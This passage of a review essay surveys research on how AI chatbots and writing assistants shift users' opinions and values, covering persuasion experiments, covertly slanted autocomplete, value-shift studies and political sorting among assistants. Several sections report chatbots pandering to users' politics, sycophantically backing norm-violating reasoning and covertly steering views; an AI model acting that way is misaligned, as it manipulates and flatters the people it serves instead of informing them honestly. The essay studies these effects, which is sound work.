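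That comparison somewhat favors the chatbots, since their conversations lasted about eight minutes and participants had agreed to pay attention. The British experiments offer a fairer test because they kept the audience the same. People who read a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved 6.1 points, while those who talked with it moved about 9. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 6.9 and 10.5. Reading a message therefore produced about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found no clear advantage for interactive or tailored messages over a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues did find an advantage for conversation, and their much larger sample makes that finding more credible, though the written message was already persuasive.

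The evidence on whether AI is more persuasive than people is mixed. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) set GPT-4 against human debaters in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. According to Teng and colleagues, GPT-4 was more persuasive than people when it had personal information about its opponent. But Huang and Wang pooled 121 experiments with 53,977 participants and found that AI and human communicators were equally good at changing attitudes and behaviour, while AI was worse at changing intentions, as summarised in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* Their analysis covers many kinds of AI communication, including newscasts, so its results may not be a good guide to the best current chatbots.

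Teng and colleagues suggest that persuasion by AI may outlast persuasion by people, because an earlier study found that conformity to other people's opinions disappears within three days. But conforming to others' opinions is different from hearing five minutes of arguments, and a person making the same arguments might have had an equally lasting effect.

A chatbot no more persuasive than a campaign volunteer could still have a larger total effect on opinions, because it can hold millions of conversations a day and a volunteer perhaps a few dozen.

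### Paid and one-sided conversations

All of these effects were measured in people who had agreed to take part in a study. In the peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, a referee objected that people who choose to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be unusually open to its arguments, and that real campaigns involve distraction and cynicism. The British participants could have left after two exchanges and still been paid, but they stayed for seven on average. This suggests that they found the conversations reasonably interesting, although they had already set time aside for a survey. Hackenburg and colleagues regard the reliance on willing participants as perhaps the most important limit on their results, because the long, fact-filled conversations that persuade best are also the hardest to get people to sit through.

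Participants may also have reported more change than they felt. According to Nature Asia (2025), those in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them. They rated the candidates again minutes after it made its case, and some may have moved the slider to be polite or to acknowledge a good point. Another referee noted that a committed supporter gives up nothing by going from 100 to 98. Such gestures should mostly disappear within a month, so the British follow-up is more valuable than any of the immediate results. None of the three studies observed what people did afterwards, such as how they voted.

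Participants in the experiments also heard from only one side. Vargiu and Nai note that in real elections, people can ignore a source and many messages compete for their attention. In the Canadian experiment, the chatbot for Mark Carney moved people 4.6 points towards him, and the one for Pierre Poilievre moved people 5.2 points towards Poilievre. If half the country talked with each, the average would hardly change, although many individuals would have moved. The experiments don't show what happens when one person hears both sides. If the chatbots persuade mainly through facts, a rival source with other facts could undo much of the effect, perhaps well within a month.

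In all three studies, chatbots could move people's opinions in either direction, so the technique doesn't favour any particular set of values. These chatbots were told to persuade, though, so the results can't be applied to assistants that merely share a lean and are helping people with tasks like writing an email.

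## Do assistants shift views during ordinary use?

People ordinarily use assistants to finish an email, understand a historical event or talk through a decision. If their views shift, it is because of what the assistant happens to suggest, emphasise or leave out. Experiments range from writing tools that researchers secretly biased to conversations with assistants told to recommend nothing. Even the assistants told to recommend nothing shifted people's views, though not for long.

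### Writing with a tilted autocomplete

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch et al., 2023), 1,506 Americans were asked to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote alone. The others had a writing assistant, built on GPT-3, that offered to continue their sentences and had a hidden instruction to argue for one side. In a survey afterwards, 45% of the people whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone and 26% of those whose assistant opposed it.

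The researchers needed two hidden instructions to produce this effect. With only the first, the model's suggestions shifted to match when people argued strongly for the other side, so the researchers added a second just before the writer's latest sentence. An ordinary autocomplete has no such instruction and would presumably go along with anyone who already holds a firm view. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what the owner of a writing tool could do than of what existing tools do.

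Members of the same team, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, followed this with two experiments on 2,582 people, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education, and GPT-3.5 offered some of them phrases supporting it. These people ended up nearly half a point closer to the suggested position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote without help. Another group read the model's arguments as a list before writing, which had less effect.

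In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, this time with suggestions from GPT-4. The researchers had asked for their opinions weeks earlier, so they could measure how each person's views changed. People whose suggestions favoured one side shifted towards that side, while the control group's views didn't change.

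About 30% of the people in the first experiment accepted none of the suggestions, and their views shifted too. This comparison is less reliable than the main one because people chose whether to accept suggestions, but that choice probably made a shift harder to detect. In the 2023 study, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions, so those who accepted none in the later study may well have started further than average from the assistant's position.

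Williams-Ceci offers several possible explanations. People may adjust their views to fit what they have just written, or work out what they think by looking at it. Or the suggestions may keep them thinking about one side's arguments. The last explanation best fits the people who accepted none of the suggestions, although reading them may also have changed what those people wrote.

The researchers told some people beforehand that the suggestions were biased and told others straight afterwards, but both groups shifted their views as much as people who weren't told. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of the people who had AI support found the suggestions reasonable and balanced.

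Warnings may work better against a chatbot that openly argues. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a general warning gave people some protection before conversations in which a model tried to change their views. A person who expects an argument can look for its weak points, which is harder to do with a phrase that appears mid-sentence and seems to finish their own thought. But a general warning had no detectable effect in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment on economic views, so the evidence is inconsistent even for open argument.

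The autocomplete experiments measured opinions soon after people had finished writing, so they can't show whether the shift lasted a month or an hour.

### Summaries that nobody tilted

A chatbot can influence people's choices without arguing for a position. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 336 people decided how to change US defence spending while talking to either a neutral chatbot or one of two that framed the subject in terms of particular values. The framing alone changed people's budget choices compared with the neutral chatbot. Some people whose own values clashed with the frame held more firmly to their original preference, so a visible slant can backfire. Here, too, the researchers had chosen the slant.

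Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, tested the slant a model shows without being asked for one. They had 1,912 Americans read summaries of two events, the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. Participants read either text from Wikipedia, a summary by GPT-4o told only to write as a historian and teacher, or a GPT-4o summary with a deliberate liberal or conservative slant. All the summaries were factually accurate. Participants then answered related opinion questions, such as when strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

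| Summary | Readers' average opinion |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, conservative slant | 3.36 |
| Wikipedia | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o, no instruction to slant | 3.57 |
| GPT-4o, liberal slant | 3.67 |

The default summary moved opinions by an average of 0.1 points compared with Wikipedia. This is a small effect, but about half that of GPT-4o text meant to sound liberal. The experiment shows that the two sources differ, but not which is closer to a fair account of a strike.

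The result is also less certain than the headline figure suggests. When Shu and colleagues analysed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, they found no significant effect of the default summary in any group. This may be only because small effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, but a further analysis found moderate evidence of no effect within each group. If that is right, part of the overall difference may have come from chance, for example if slightly more liberals happened to get the default summary.

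The researchers deliberately chose obscure events. One of them, Daniel Karell, guesses in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) that summaries of the September 11 attacks would have had no effect, because people already have firm views about them. This fits the finding that persuasion worked best on the psychedelics ballot measure, a subject few people had thought about.

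### Talking through a dilemma

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) measured values, rather than the attitudes measured in both of these lines of research, and used assistants instructed not to push users in any direction. Its three dilemmas came from real Reddit posts. In the first, the writer must choose between a better-paid, more senior job in another city and staying in a city that their partner likes. In the second, an 18-year-old wants to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wants him to study law for the family's reputation. In the third, a 23-year-old is about to move out of a household that relies on him for rent and for the care of a disabled sibling.

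The 200 participants, all US adults, went through three rounds. In each round they read a different dilemma, wrote at least 30 words of advice to the person facing it, and then answered a questionnaire about their own values. Only the second round involved AI. In that round, before writing their advice, 150 people discussed the dilemma for up to ten minutes with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash (50 people per model). The other 50, the control group, read a fixed text of about 350 words, which the researchers compiled from the same three models' restatements of the considerations already in the dilemma.

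The researchers told the assistants to act as a "thinking partner" that helps people reason but never recommends a decision or argues for a value. Every conversation also opened with the same prewritten question about what was worth weighing. This stopped people from revealing a preference in their first message, which a sycophantic assistant might have repeated back.

The questionnaire, by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, consists of short portraits of people with different priorities. Respondents rate how similar each person is to them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). The full version has 57 portraits. Rahman and colleagues divided these into three sets of 19 and used a different set in each round, so that nobody could repeat an earlier answer. They had tested the sets on 100 other people and found similar results, and they varied the order of the sets to cancel out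 the remaining differences.

Schwartz sorts values into four groups:

- **Openness to change** covers independence, novelty and pleasure.
- **Self-enhancement** covers achievement and power.
- **Conservation** covers security, tradition and conformity.
- **Self-transcendence** covers concern for other people and for the wider world.

The first two groups mostly serve a person's own interests, and the last two govern relations with others. The personal-versus-social score is the average of the seven answers on the first two groups minus the average of the ten answers on the last two. Someone who averages 4.0 on the personal portraits and 4.4 on the social ones scores −0.4, which is about the participants' starting score.

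After the conversations, scores had risen 0.43 points more with ChatGPT than in the control group, 0.38 more with Claude and 0.31 more with Gemini. A person's score would change by this much if they raised two or three of the seven personal answers by one step and kept all other answers the same. On average, users of all three assistants went from slightly favouring social values to slightly favouring personal ones.

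Most of the change was in self-enhancement. People identified more with the portraits about achievement and power, but their ratings of the portraits about caring for others hardly fell. If the woman with the job offer shifted in the same way, she would care about her father almost as much as before, but the promotion would matter more to her.

Users tended to shift in the same direction, but their rankings of values did not detectably become more alike. The shift appeared with assistants from three competing companies, so a quirk of one product is unlikely to be the cause. Rahman and colleagues suggest that the models themselves lean in this direction, since earlier tests placed their values close to those of rich Western countries, where people give more weight to autonomy and achievement.

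That is plausible, but the study didn't measure whether the assistants' replies gave more space to personal considerations. Any kind of conversation might have had the same effect. People who talked with an assistant spent about four minutes longer on the second round than those who read the fixed text, and spending extra time on a stranger's problem may lead people to concentrate on what that stranger wants. No group discussed the dilemma with another person or spent the extra minutes thinking alone. If talking with a sensible friend shifts people's views just as far in the same direction, the result is weak evidence about the values of assistants. A further study could keep the rule against recommendations but have some assistants raise the social considerations first, to see whether the shift reverses.

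The researchers also didn't score which option people recommended, so it isn't known whether more of them told the writer to take the job. The conversations did influence the advice, which shared more words and ideas with the participant's own conversation than with someone else's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma. People wrote this advice before they answered the questionnaire, so they may have partly inferred their values from what they had just written, as Williams-Ceci suggests for autocomplete.

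### Why this shift faded

By the end of the third round, which took about six minutes, the three groups of users had come within 0.1 points of the control group.

However, the users' scores didn't fall all the way back to their starting level. They dropped by 0.20 to 0.27 points between the second and third rounds, while the control group's score rose by 0.11, and that rise closed about a third of the gap. Everyone finished somewhat more focused on personal values than at the start. Perhaps giving advice on three such dilemmas in a row has this effect with or without a conversation. If so, the users should be compared with the control group rather than with their own starting scores, and the effect of the conversation had almost disappeared.

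In the experiment by Teng and colleagues, by contrast, shifts in moral judgements after five minutes with a persuasive chatbot lasted at least two weeks. Some of that persistence may be regression to the mean, so the contrast could be smaller than it looks. But the experiments also differ in two ways that could explain any real contrast.

One possible explanation is the difference between priming and argument. With priming, a recent experience makes some ideas come to mind more easily. The effect fades as time passes and other ideas take their place, and a new dilemma brings up many other ideas. An argument gives a person a reason or a fact to recall later. That would also explain why more than a third of the effect of the British political conversations, which were full of factual claims, remained after a month.

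The experiments also measured different things. Teng and colleagues had people judge the same situations again, so someone who had decided that a manager's favouritism was worse than it first seemed could remember that verdict and repeat it. Rahman and colleagues asked about general priorities, using new portraits after a new dilemma, so participants had no earlier verdict to remember. Those participants may have kept a changed opinion about the dilemma they had discussed, but nobody asked them about it again.

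The difference between priming and argument is probably the more important of the two. Rahman and colleagues mention an experiment by Sharon Arieli, Adam Grant and Lilach Sagiv, in which a 30-minute exercise designed to make people care more about others still had a detectable effect on reported values four weeks later. So answers to questions about general values can stay changed for weeks if people have worked through reasons for the change. A direct test would compare two assistants, one that argues and one that only discusses, then ask people two weeks later about both the original dilemma and their general values.

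A shift that lasts a few minutes can still matter if someone makes a decision during those minutes. Rahman and colleagues point out that the values on a person's mind when they choose best predict the choice. People also tend to consult an assistant when they are about to choose. If the woman accepts the job before closing the chat, she moves five hours away whatever her priorities are the next morning. Advice could produce the 20,000 extra movers of the earlier example this way, without a lasting change in anyone's values. But most people sleep on a decision like that, and they have usually talked to somebody else before they decide.

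### Could brief shifts add up?

People who use an assistant every day would get the same nudge again and again. Whether the nudges accumulate depends on how much of one is left when the next arrives. Suppose each conversation moves a person's score by s, and a share r of any existing shift survives until the next conversation. In the long run, the shift settles at s / (1 − r) just after each conversation and rs / (1 − r) just before the next. With s = 0.4, roughly what Rahman and colleagues found, this gives:

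| Share surviving until the next conversation | Long-run shift just before a conversation | Long-run shift just after one |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 80% | 1.60 | 2.00 |

If almost none of the shift in a person's priorities lasts from one conversation to the next, a thousand conversations have about the same effect as one, but if half of it lasts, their everyday priorities end up as far from the starting point as they were right after the first conversation.

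The third round of the experiment suggests that r is close to zero, but the estimate is imprecise. With 50 people in each group, the margin of error on each comparison is roughly a quarter of a point, so the study could have missed a substantial remaining part of the original shift. However, the third round came only minutes after the conversation, and less of the shift would presumably remain the next day.

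The calculation also assumes that s and r stay the same, but they may change. People could get used to an assistant's habits and respond less, or they could start thinking of a consideration on their own because it comes up every day. Repeated shifts might also have a lasting effect by changing what people do. After five years in a new city among ambitious colleagues, the woman might well put her career first, and the assistant would have contributed only a little to that change.

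Karell thinks the small effects of slanted summaries might accumulate over many uses of a chatbot, but says this needs more research. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports some evidence of accumulation in a much simpler task. People judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy overall, then saw a biased AI's answer and could change their own. Over 300 trials, they changed their answer about a third of the time when the AI disagreed, and interacting with the AI made their own judgements more biased. But they made the same kind of snap judgement hundreds of times, which is much more consistent training than someone gets from asking an assistant about a job in March and a boyfriend in June.

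### What a long trial looks like

Only a long trial in people's normal lives could settle the question, and researchers have run such a trial for social media. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) studied American users of X for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. At the time, users could choose between a chronological feed, which showed posts from accounts they followed in order of time, and an algorithmic feed, which reordered these posts and added others. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it, which required no help from X. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, about 85% said they had mostly or always kept to their assigned feed.

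The algorithmic feed promoted conservative content. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic one were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Across all the questions on policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations. Neither their party loyalties nor their feelings towards the two parties detectably changed.

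Seven weeks of ordinary use of a slanted source changed opinions on current issues by a small but measurable amount, but did not change deeper loyalties. This is some reason to expect that repeated exposure to an assistant would change attitudes before values. However, assistants differ from feeds in many ways. For example, a feed shows people political posts whether or not they ask for them, while most conversations with assistants don't involve politics.

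Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect. People who switched from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one kept much the same views as those who stayed. Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason. The algorithm had led some users to follow conservative activists, and those users kept following them after it was turned off, so its influence on their feeds continued.

*Long-term Measurements*, a review by Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), describes multi-week trials of chatbots, but none of them tracked political views or general values. They include a four-week trial on loneliness and socialising, another on psychological dependence, a 12-week study of intimacy and self-disclosure, and a three-week trial of how sycophantic assistants affect people's views of their relationships. These trials show that researchers can keep people talking to chatbots for weeks under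 controlled conditions. Mitchell and colleagues recommend questionnaires like Schwartz's for tracking political views and values. They also warn that participants drop out of long studies, and that people may behave differently when they know someone is recording their conversations.

A trial on values would have to be large. A simple comparison of two groups needs about 1,100 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.12 standard deviations, and more than 6,000 in each for an effect of 0.05. Measuring participants' values beforehand would reduce these numbers.

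The results from X also suggest that a trial that takes assistants away from half of a group of regular users could miss a real influence on their values. If assistants have already changed what those users do and whom they talk to, their values might not drift back. Researchers could instead recruit people who have never used an assistant, but such people are getting scarcer and are probably unusual in other ways. It may be better to give every participant an assistant, with one version that tends to raise career points first and another that starts with family. After several months, the researchers could compare the two groups' values, then give everyone the same version and measure again later to see whether any difference lasted.

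## Do users become more alike?

People's views can all shift in the same direction and still differ as much as before. To find out whether users become more alike, researchers have to measure how much their views vary before and after they use an assistant, and compare the change with that in similar people who didn't use one. They need the comparison because people also become more or less alike for other reasons, such as the influence of their friends.

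Spread is harder to measure than an average. In a random sample of 50 people, the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is typically about 10% too high or too low by chance. A study can therefore be large enough to detect a change in people's average but far too small to detect that they became more alike.

### A common shift without convergence

Rahman and colleagues found that talking through a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini briefly moved people towards personal values. They also checked whether those people became more alike, by measuring how far each participant's profile across Schwartz's four groups of values was from the average profile of everyone else in the same condition. Straight after the conversations, these distances had not shrunk significantly compared with those in the control group, which had read a fixed text.

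By the end of the third round, the distances had shrunk by 8% to 22% among users of the three assistants and had grown by 11.5% in the control group. The difference from the control group was statistically significant for ChatGPT and Gemini but not for Claude.

Even so, people had not moved towards a shared ranking of values. A profile has a direction (which values a person puts above which) and a strength (how sharply the person separates them). Two people who both put caring for others above achievement, one by four points and the other by one, share a direction but differ in strength. Relative to the control group, the variation in strength fell by 39% of its starting level. The variation in direction fell by only 5%, which could easily be chance, and just after the conversations it had, if anything, risen slightly. About half of the difference in overall spread arose because the control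 group became more varied. The timing is also odd, because a pull towards the assistant should make people most alike when it has moved them furthest, yet the average shift had almost disappeared by the third round.

The study could still have missed substantial convergence, because it could reliably detect only changes in spread of about a quarter or more. If the assistants pulled everyone a fifth of the way towards +1.6 on the personal-versus-social score, the spread on that score would shrink by a fifth. The average, which started at about −0.4, would rise by 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points, roughly what the study found. With 50 people in each group, the researchers would probably have noticed the rise in the average but missed the smaller spread.

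The researchers also checked whether the advice people wrote became more alike. The assistants gave different users very similar replies about the same dilemma, with an average similarity of 0.88 to 0.90 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The users' own messages averaged only 0.49 to 0.56. Even so, the users' advice became no more alike than the control group's. But control participants with the same dilemma all read the same text, which the researchers had compiled from the three assistants' output. If reading any AI text makes people's advice more alike, this comparison would hide the effect.

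### Similar writing, different people

Studies of writing find convergence more readily. *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* (Han, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which access to AI-generated ideas made different people's creative writing more similar, though it also improved some measures of individual performance. Perhaps stories converged when advice didn't because a dilemma already supplies most of what there is to write about, whereas someone inventing a story may use the assistant's idea instead of one that nobody else would have had.

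Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) studied Indian and American writers. According to Rahman and colleagues' summary, AI suggestions pulled non-Western users' writing towards Western conventions unless the users prompted against it. Groups can converge like this without the people within each group becoming more alike. Suppose two equally large countries average 4 and 6 on some scale, with a variance of 2 within each. The variance of the whole population is then 3, because the difference between the countries adds 1. If an assistant moves the first country's average to 5.5 and changes nothing else, the total variance falls to about 2.06, although each country is as varied as before. An experiment only in the first country would find a common shift, and one only in the second would find no change. Rahman and colleagues tested only Americans, whose values were probably closer to the assistants'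 than most people's are.

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, review evidence that writing styles are becoming less varied on Reddit and in scientific writing. They attribute this partly to how language models work. Models predict likely words, so they favour common phrasings over rare ones, and training on raters' preferences seems to narrow their style further. They also worry that perspectives and ways of reasoning could become more alike, because an assistant that offers millions of people the same starting points may affect which ideas come to mind.

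But one of the review's main findings is that text a model has written or revised gives fewer clues to its author's personality and background. So as writing becomes more uniform, it becomes a worse guide to how much the writers differ, including in their values. An assistant that polishes the emails of a blunt person and a timid one, for example, may make the emails almost indistinguishable without changing either person's temperament. College application essays, another of the review's examples, are also hard to interpret because applicants try to write what they think a university wants to read. If their essays converge, it may only be because applicants have got better at guessing what that is.

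Varied writing can also be mistaken for evidence that users' values aren't shifting together. The values of Rahman and colleagues' participants shifted in the same direction, even though the advice they wrote was as varied as the control group's.

People may adjust their views to fit what they have just written, which is one explanation for the effect of slanted autocomplete. If that happens often, uniform writing could eventually make people's views more alike. Counting similar sentences can't test this. Researchers would need to have people write with an assistant for some weeks, then measure how much their values differ when they aren't using one.

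### Networks of people and machines

People also pass on what they get from assistants. Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues studied this in *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026), using a grid of 25 positions that each held a short statement on whether red meat causes cancer and cardiovascular disease. At the start, the answer was yes in about half of the statements and no in the other half. In each of eight rounds, a new participant took over each position, read the statements around it, picked the one they thought the group would most likely agree with, and rewrote it. The participants were all human, all copies of the model Grok-4-Fast, or half of each.

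The researchers coded each statement as 1 (yes), −1 (no) or 0 (neutral or both) and measured polarisation as the variance of these codes. The variance started close to its maximum of 1. After eight rounds it was 0.45 in the human network, 0.36 on average in the AI networks and 0.20 in the mixed network, where no statements denying a link remained.

Less than half as much disagreement remained in the mixed network of humans and AIs as in the human network, but Gaubert and colleagues ran each of these two networks only once. They ran the AI network 21 times, and the uncertainty they report for its average (0.22 to 0.49) implies that single runs typically differed from that average by about 0.3. If human and mixed networks vary as much, a gap of 0.25 between one run of each could easily be due to chance.

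The task also encouraged agreement, because the researchers asked what the group would accept. When they instead asked AI-only networks for the models' own opinions, the final figure rose from 0.36 to 0.57, so changing the instructions mattered about as much as changing who took part. The statements about meat became more uniform, but each person took part in only one round, so nobody's views had a chance to converge. Gaubert and colleagues present the experiment as a promising method, and it is one, but it is very weak evidence about how assistants affect a population.

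### When the assistant moves towards the user

*Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025) found that an assistant's position moved toward people's views more than their views moved toward its position. This is nearly the opposite of the simplest pull model, in which the assistant's position stays fixed and people move toward it. The researchers gave each of 266 Americans one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. Some debated the topic for at least ten minutes with GPT-4o, which the researchers had set up to start on the opposite side. Others read a fixed statement against their view and could search the web.

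On a five-point scale, people who debated with the standard chatbot changed their ratings by only 0.12 points more than people who read the statement, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.48). GPT-4o's ratings changed by 1.20 points, usually from firm opposition to near neutral. The gap between the person's rating and the chatbot's shrank from 3.46 points to 1.71, mostly because the chatbot moved toward the person's position. It moved slightly further when it had personal information about the user. Participants noticed that the gap had shrunk but greatly underestimated the change.

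The small effect on people, 0.12 points, is only what a debate added to the effect of reading an opposing argument. People who only read the argument still changed their ratings by about 0.75 points on average, in one direction or the other. In the British persuasion experiments, a conversation moved people about 3 points out of 100 further than a written message did, which is also about 0.12 on a five-point scale, so the two results may not conflict. The more important finding for convergence is that an assistant may abandon much of its position within a single conversation unless instructed to keep it. When that happens, a user who argues back is pulled toward the assistant's original view much less than its first answer would suggest.

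Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026), in *AI Pandering*, tested whether ChatGPT and Grok tell people different things depending on their politics. They had DeepSeek simulate users with five outlooks, from the populist right to the anti-establishment left, and talk with each chatbot about immigration, elections and vaccines. According to the abstract, the chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations and recommended different news sources to different users.

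Their factual answers varied much less. Asked whether many illegal immigrants voted in the 2020 presidential election, ChatGPT gave a clear "no" about 60% to 70% of the time to users on the far right, compared with over 85% for centrists and liberals. Its softer answers typically acknowledged "concerns" before adding that investigations had found no evidence. Its answers on the causes of global warming and the safety of vaccines hardly depended on who was asking.

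Bisbee and colleagues describe their estimates as a ceiling, because DeepSeek expresses political views more clearly and consistently than most real people do. It also had instructions to persuade the chatbot, while many real users just ask a question and read the answer. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) found a smaller effect from a weaker cue. When an AI agent's memory identified the user as a Republican, the first three sources it cited shifted to the right, by about as much as replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in every fifth answer. This was the average across six models, and the shift was significant in only two, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Identifying the user as a Democrat made no significant difference compared with having no memory, possibly because the citations already leaned left.

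Tailoring of this sort mostly preserves differences, because an assistant that repeats each user's own position doesn't move users towards a shared one. But assistants may tailor their answers to a political type rather than to the individual. Timoneda found that Grok also accommodated scripted users on gun control, a subject on which they had revealed no view. Someone who is conservative about abortion but undecided about guns might then hear the standard conservative answer on both. Such answers could make people within each political camp more alike while widening the divide between camps.

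One-sided tailoring, such as Grok's accommodation of only conservatives on abortion, can bring the two sides slightly closer together by moving just one of them. Suppose liberals stand at 9 and conservatives at 1 on a scale from 0 to 10, and Grok answers 5 to liberals and 1 to conservatives. If users move 5% of the way toward the answer they get, liberals shift to 8.8 and conservatives stay at 1.

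### Sycophancy, extremity and groups

*AI Pandering* hints that assistants could make users more extreme. The chatbots accommodated the most extreme users most and sometimes encouraged them to act on their views in the real world. But these users were simulated and instructed to stick to their positions, so the audit couldn't show whether real people would become more extreme.

*GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (Grisold and Schneider, 2026) cites work by Cheng and colleagues on how people respond to such agreement. Models often backed users' reasoning even when it went against social norms. The agreement affected how users judged a situation and whether they wanted to use the model again. The effect on repeat use could make sycophancy persist, since people would keep returning to the assistants least likely to change their minds.

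Grisold and Schneider simulated 50,000 group discussions of 50 controversial statements, using language models to play both the people and the assistant. Over seven rounds, each simulated person heard from someone in their network and, in most versions, from an assistant that was neutral, agreed with them or disagreed with them. The researchers then compared the average ratings in discussions with and without an assistant.

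Assistants had the largest effects when they were given a person's profile, such as their religion, and also took a side. In mixed networks, a disagreeing assistant moved the average by 0.12 points on a five-point scale without the profile and 0.21 with it. A neutral assistant without the profile moved it by 0.07 in mixed networks and 0.12 in groups of similar people. Grisold and Schneider suggest that similar people push one another towards the extremes and that a neutral assistant interrupts this.

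If that is right, neutral assistants could bring opposing groups closer together by moderating each separately. But the simulation measured only changes in the average, so it does not show whether the spread fell. Profiles also played a large role in the simulation, whereas personal information added very little to persuasion in the British experiments on real people. The British experiments are the better guide here, because a language model playing a religious voter may exaggerate how much an appeal to religion matters.

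### Choosing an assistant by its politics

People can also avoid a common influence by choosing different assistants. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) draws on an experiment in which 1,884 Americans compared answers from four AI systems and chose which to use. Republicans chose Grok more often than Democrats did, and Claude less often. The difference between the parties was about 10 percentage points in the first task and 20 in a later one that paid people for accurate answers. 71% of participants returned to a model they had preferred earlier, though they may simply have thought it was better.

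People can sort themselves among assistants more easily if they can see how each one leans. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent* (2026), most participants could tell which way a fact-checking chatbot leaned when researchers had designed it to favour the left or the right. An ordinary assistant's slant is probably harder to spot.

Sorting drives people apart only if the assistants are further apart than their users. Suppose Democrats stand at 3 and Republicans at 7, while one assistant stands at 4 and another at 6. Even if every Democrat uses the first and every Republican the second, the pull model shrinks the gap between the parties from 4 points towards 2. If only 60% of each party uses the closer assistant, the average Democrat moves towards 4.8 and the average Republican towards 5.2. Existing assistants may well be closer together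 than their users are. Even Grok and Arya, which their makers present as conservative alternatives, leaned left more often than not in a Washington Post test described in The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

The assistants might not stay similar. Törnberg and colleagues trained pairs of identical models on simulated feedback, 90% of it from Democrats for one copy and 90% from Republicans for the other. The copies then gave different answers to between 12% and 41% of 160 new political questions, depending on the model. The researchers had no pairs trained on the same feedback for comparison, so some of these differences may have been random. But in every run, the copy trained mainly on Democratic feedback gave answers that were, on average, more popular with Democrats.

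In an accompanying simulation, 5,000 users repeatedly chose among four models by political fit, and each model then learned from the users who had chosen it. Small initial differences between the models grew only if users cared enough about political fit and the models responded strongly enough to feedback. The real data on people's choices fit either outcome.

The 90/10 split was a stress test, far more lopsided than a 20-point gap in people's choices would produce. Gentler training on the same kind of feedback left the copies of two models disagreeing on only 3% to 4% of questions. Companies can also largely prevent the problem by mixing feedback from different audiences, which cut disagreement between the copies of a small model from 32% to 4%. Törnberg and colleagues point out that a company can do this only for its own users, so it won't help much if supporters of the two parties choose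 rival companies.

### Avoiding what sounds like AI

Some people may react against an assistant's influence once they can recognise it. The best-known case is the word "delve", which early versions of ChatGPT used unusually often. Han describes research by Yakura and colleagues, who found that people said it more in podcasts after ChatGPT's release and that its use later fell back in several kinds of podcast. People may have dropped the word because it had started to sound like a machine. However, newer models stopped favouring it at about the same time, so people may have said it less just because they were hearing it less.

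The spread of "delve" may have made speech more varied rather than more uniform. Suppose people choose between two words and say "explore" 90% of the time and "delve" 10%. Two randomly chosen uses then match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). If "delve" rises to 30%, they match only 58% of the time. Speech becomes more varied until "delve" accounts for half of all uses, then more uniform as its share rises further. Similarly, an assistant that persuaded many people to adopt a rare ranking of career and family would at first make the population more divided.

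A backlash against AI's influence seems less likely to protect people's values than their vocabulary. The word "delve" is easy to notice and easy to stop using. But if ChatGPT gives someone the idea that a promotion matters more than living near her parents, her friends can't tell where the idea came from, and she may not know either. Political values are a partial exception, because people may learn to associate a position with a particular company or party. Telling people that ChatGPT leaned towards the other side made its arguments about economics less persuasive, though most of the effect remained.

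### Together, apart or neither

Assistants are most likely to make users' views more alike on unfamiliar questions with fairly settled answers, such as the effects of a policy that few users have thought about. On these questions, assistants tend to give everyone the same answer, and users have few firm views to defend. People who start far from that answer then have the most room to move toward it. To keep users' views closer together, the effect also has to last beyond a single task, as it can when people remember a fact for months.

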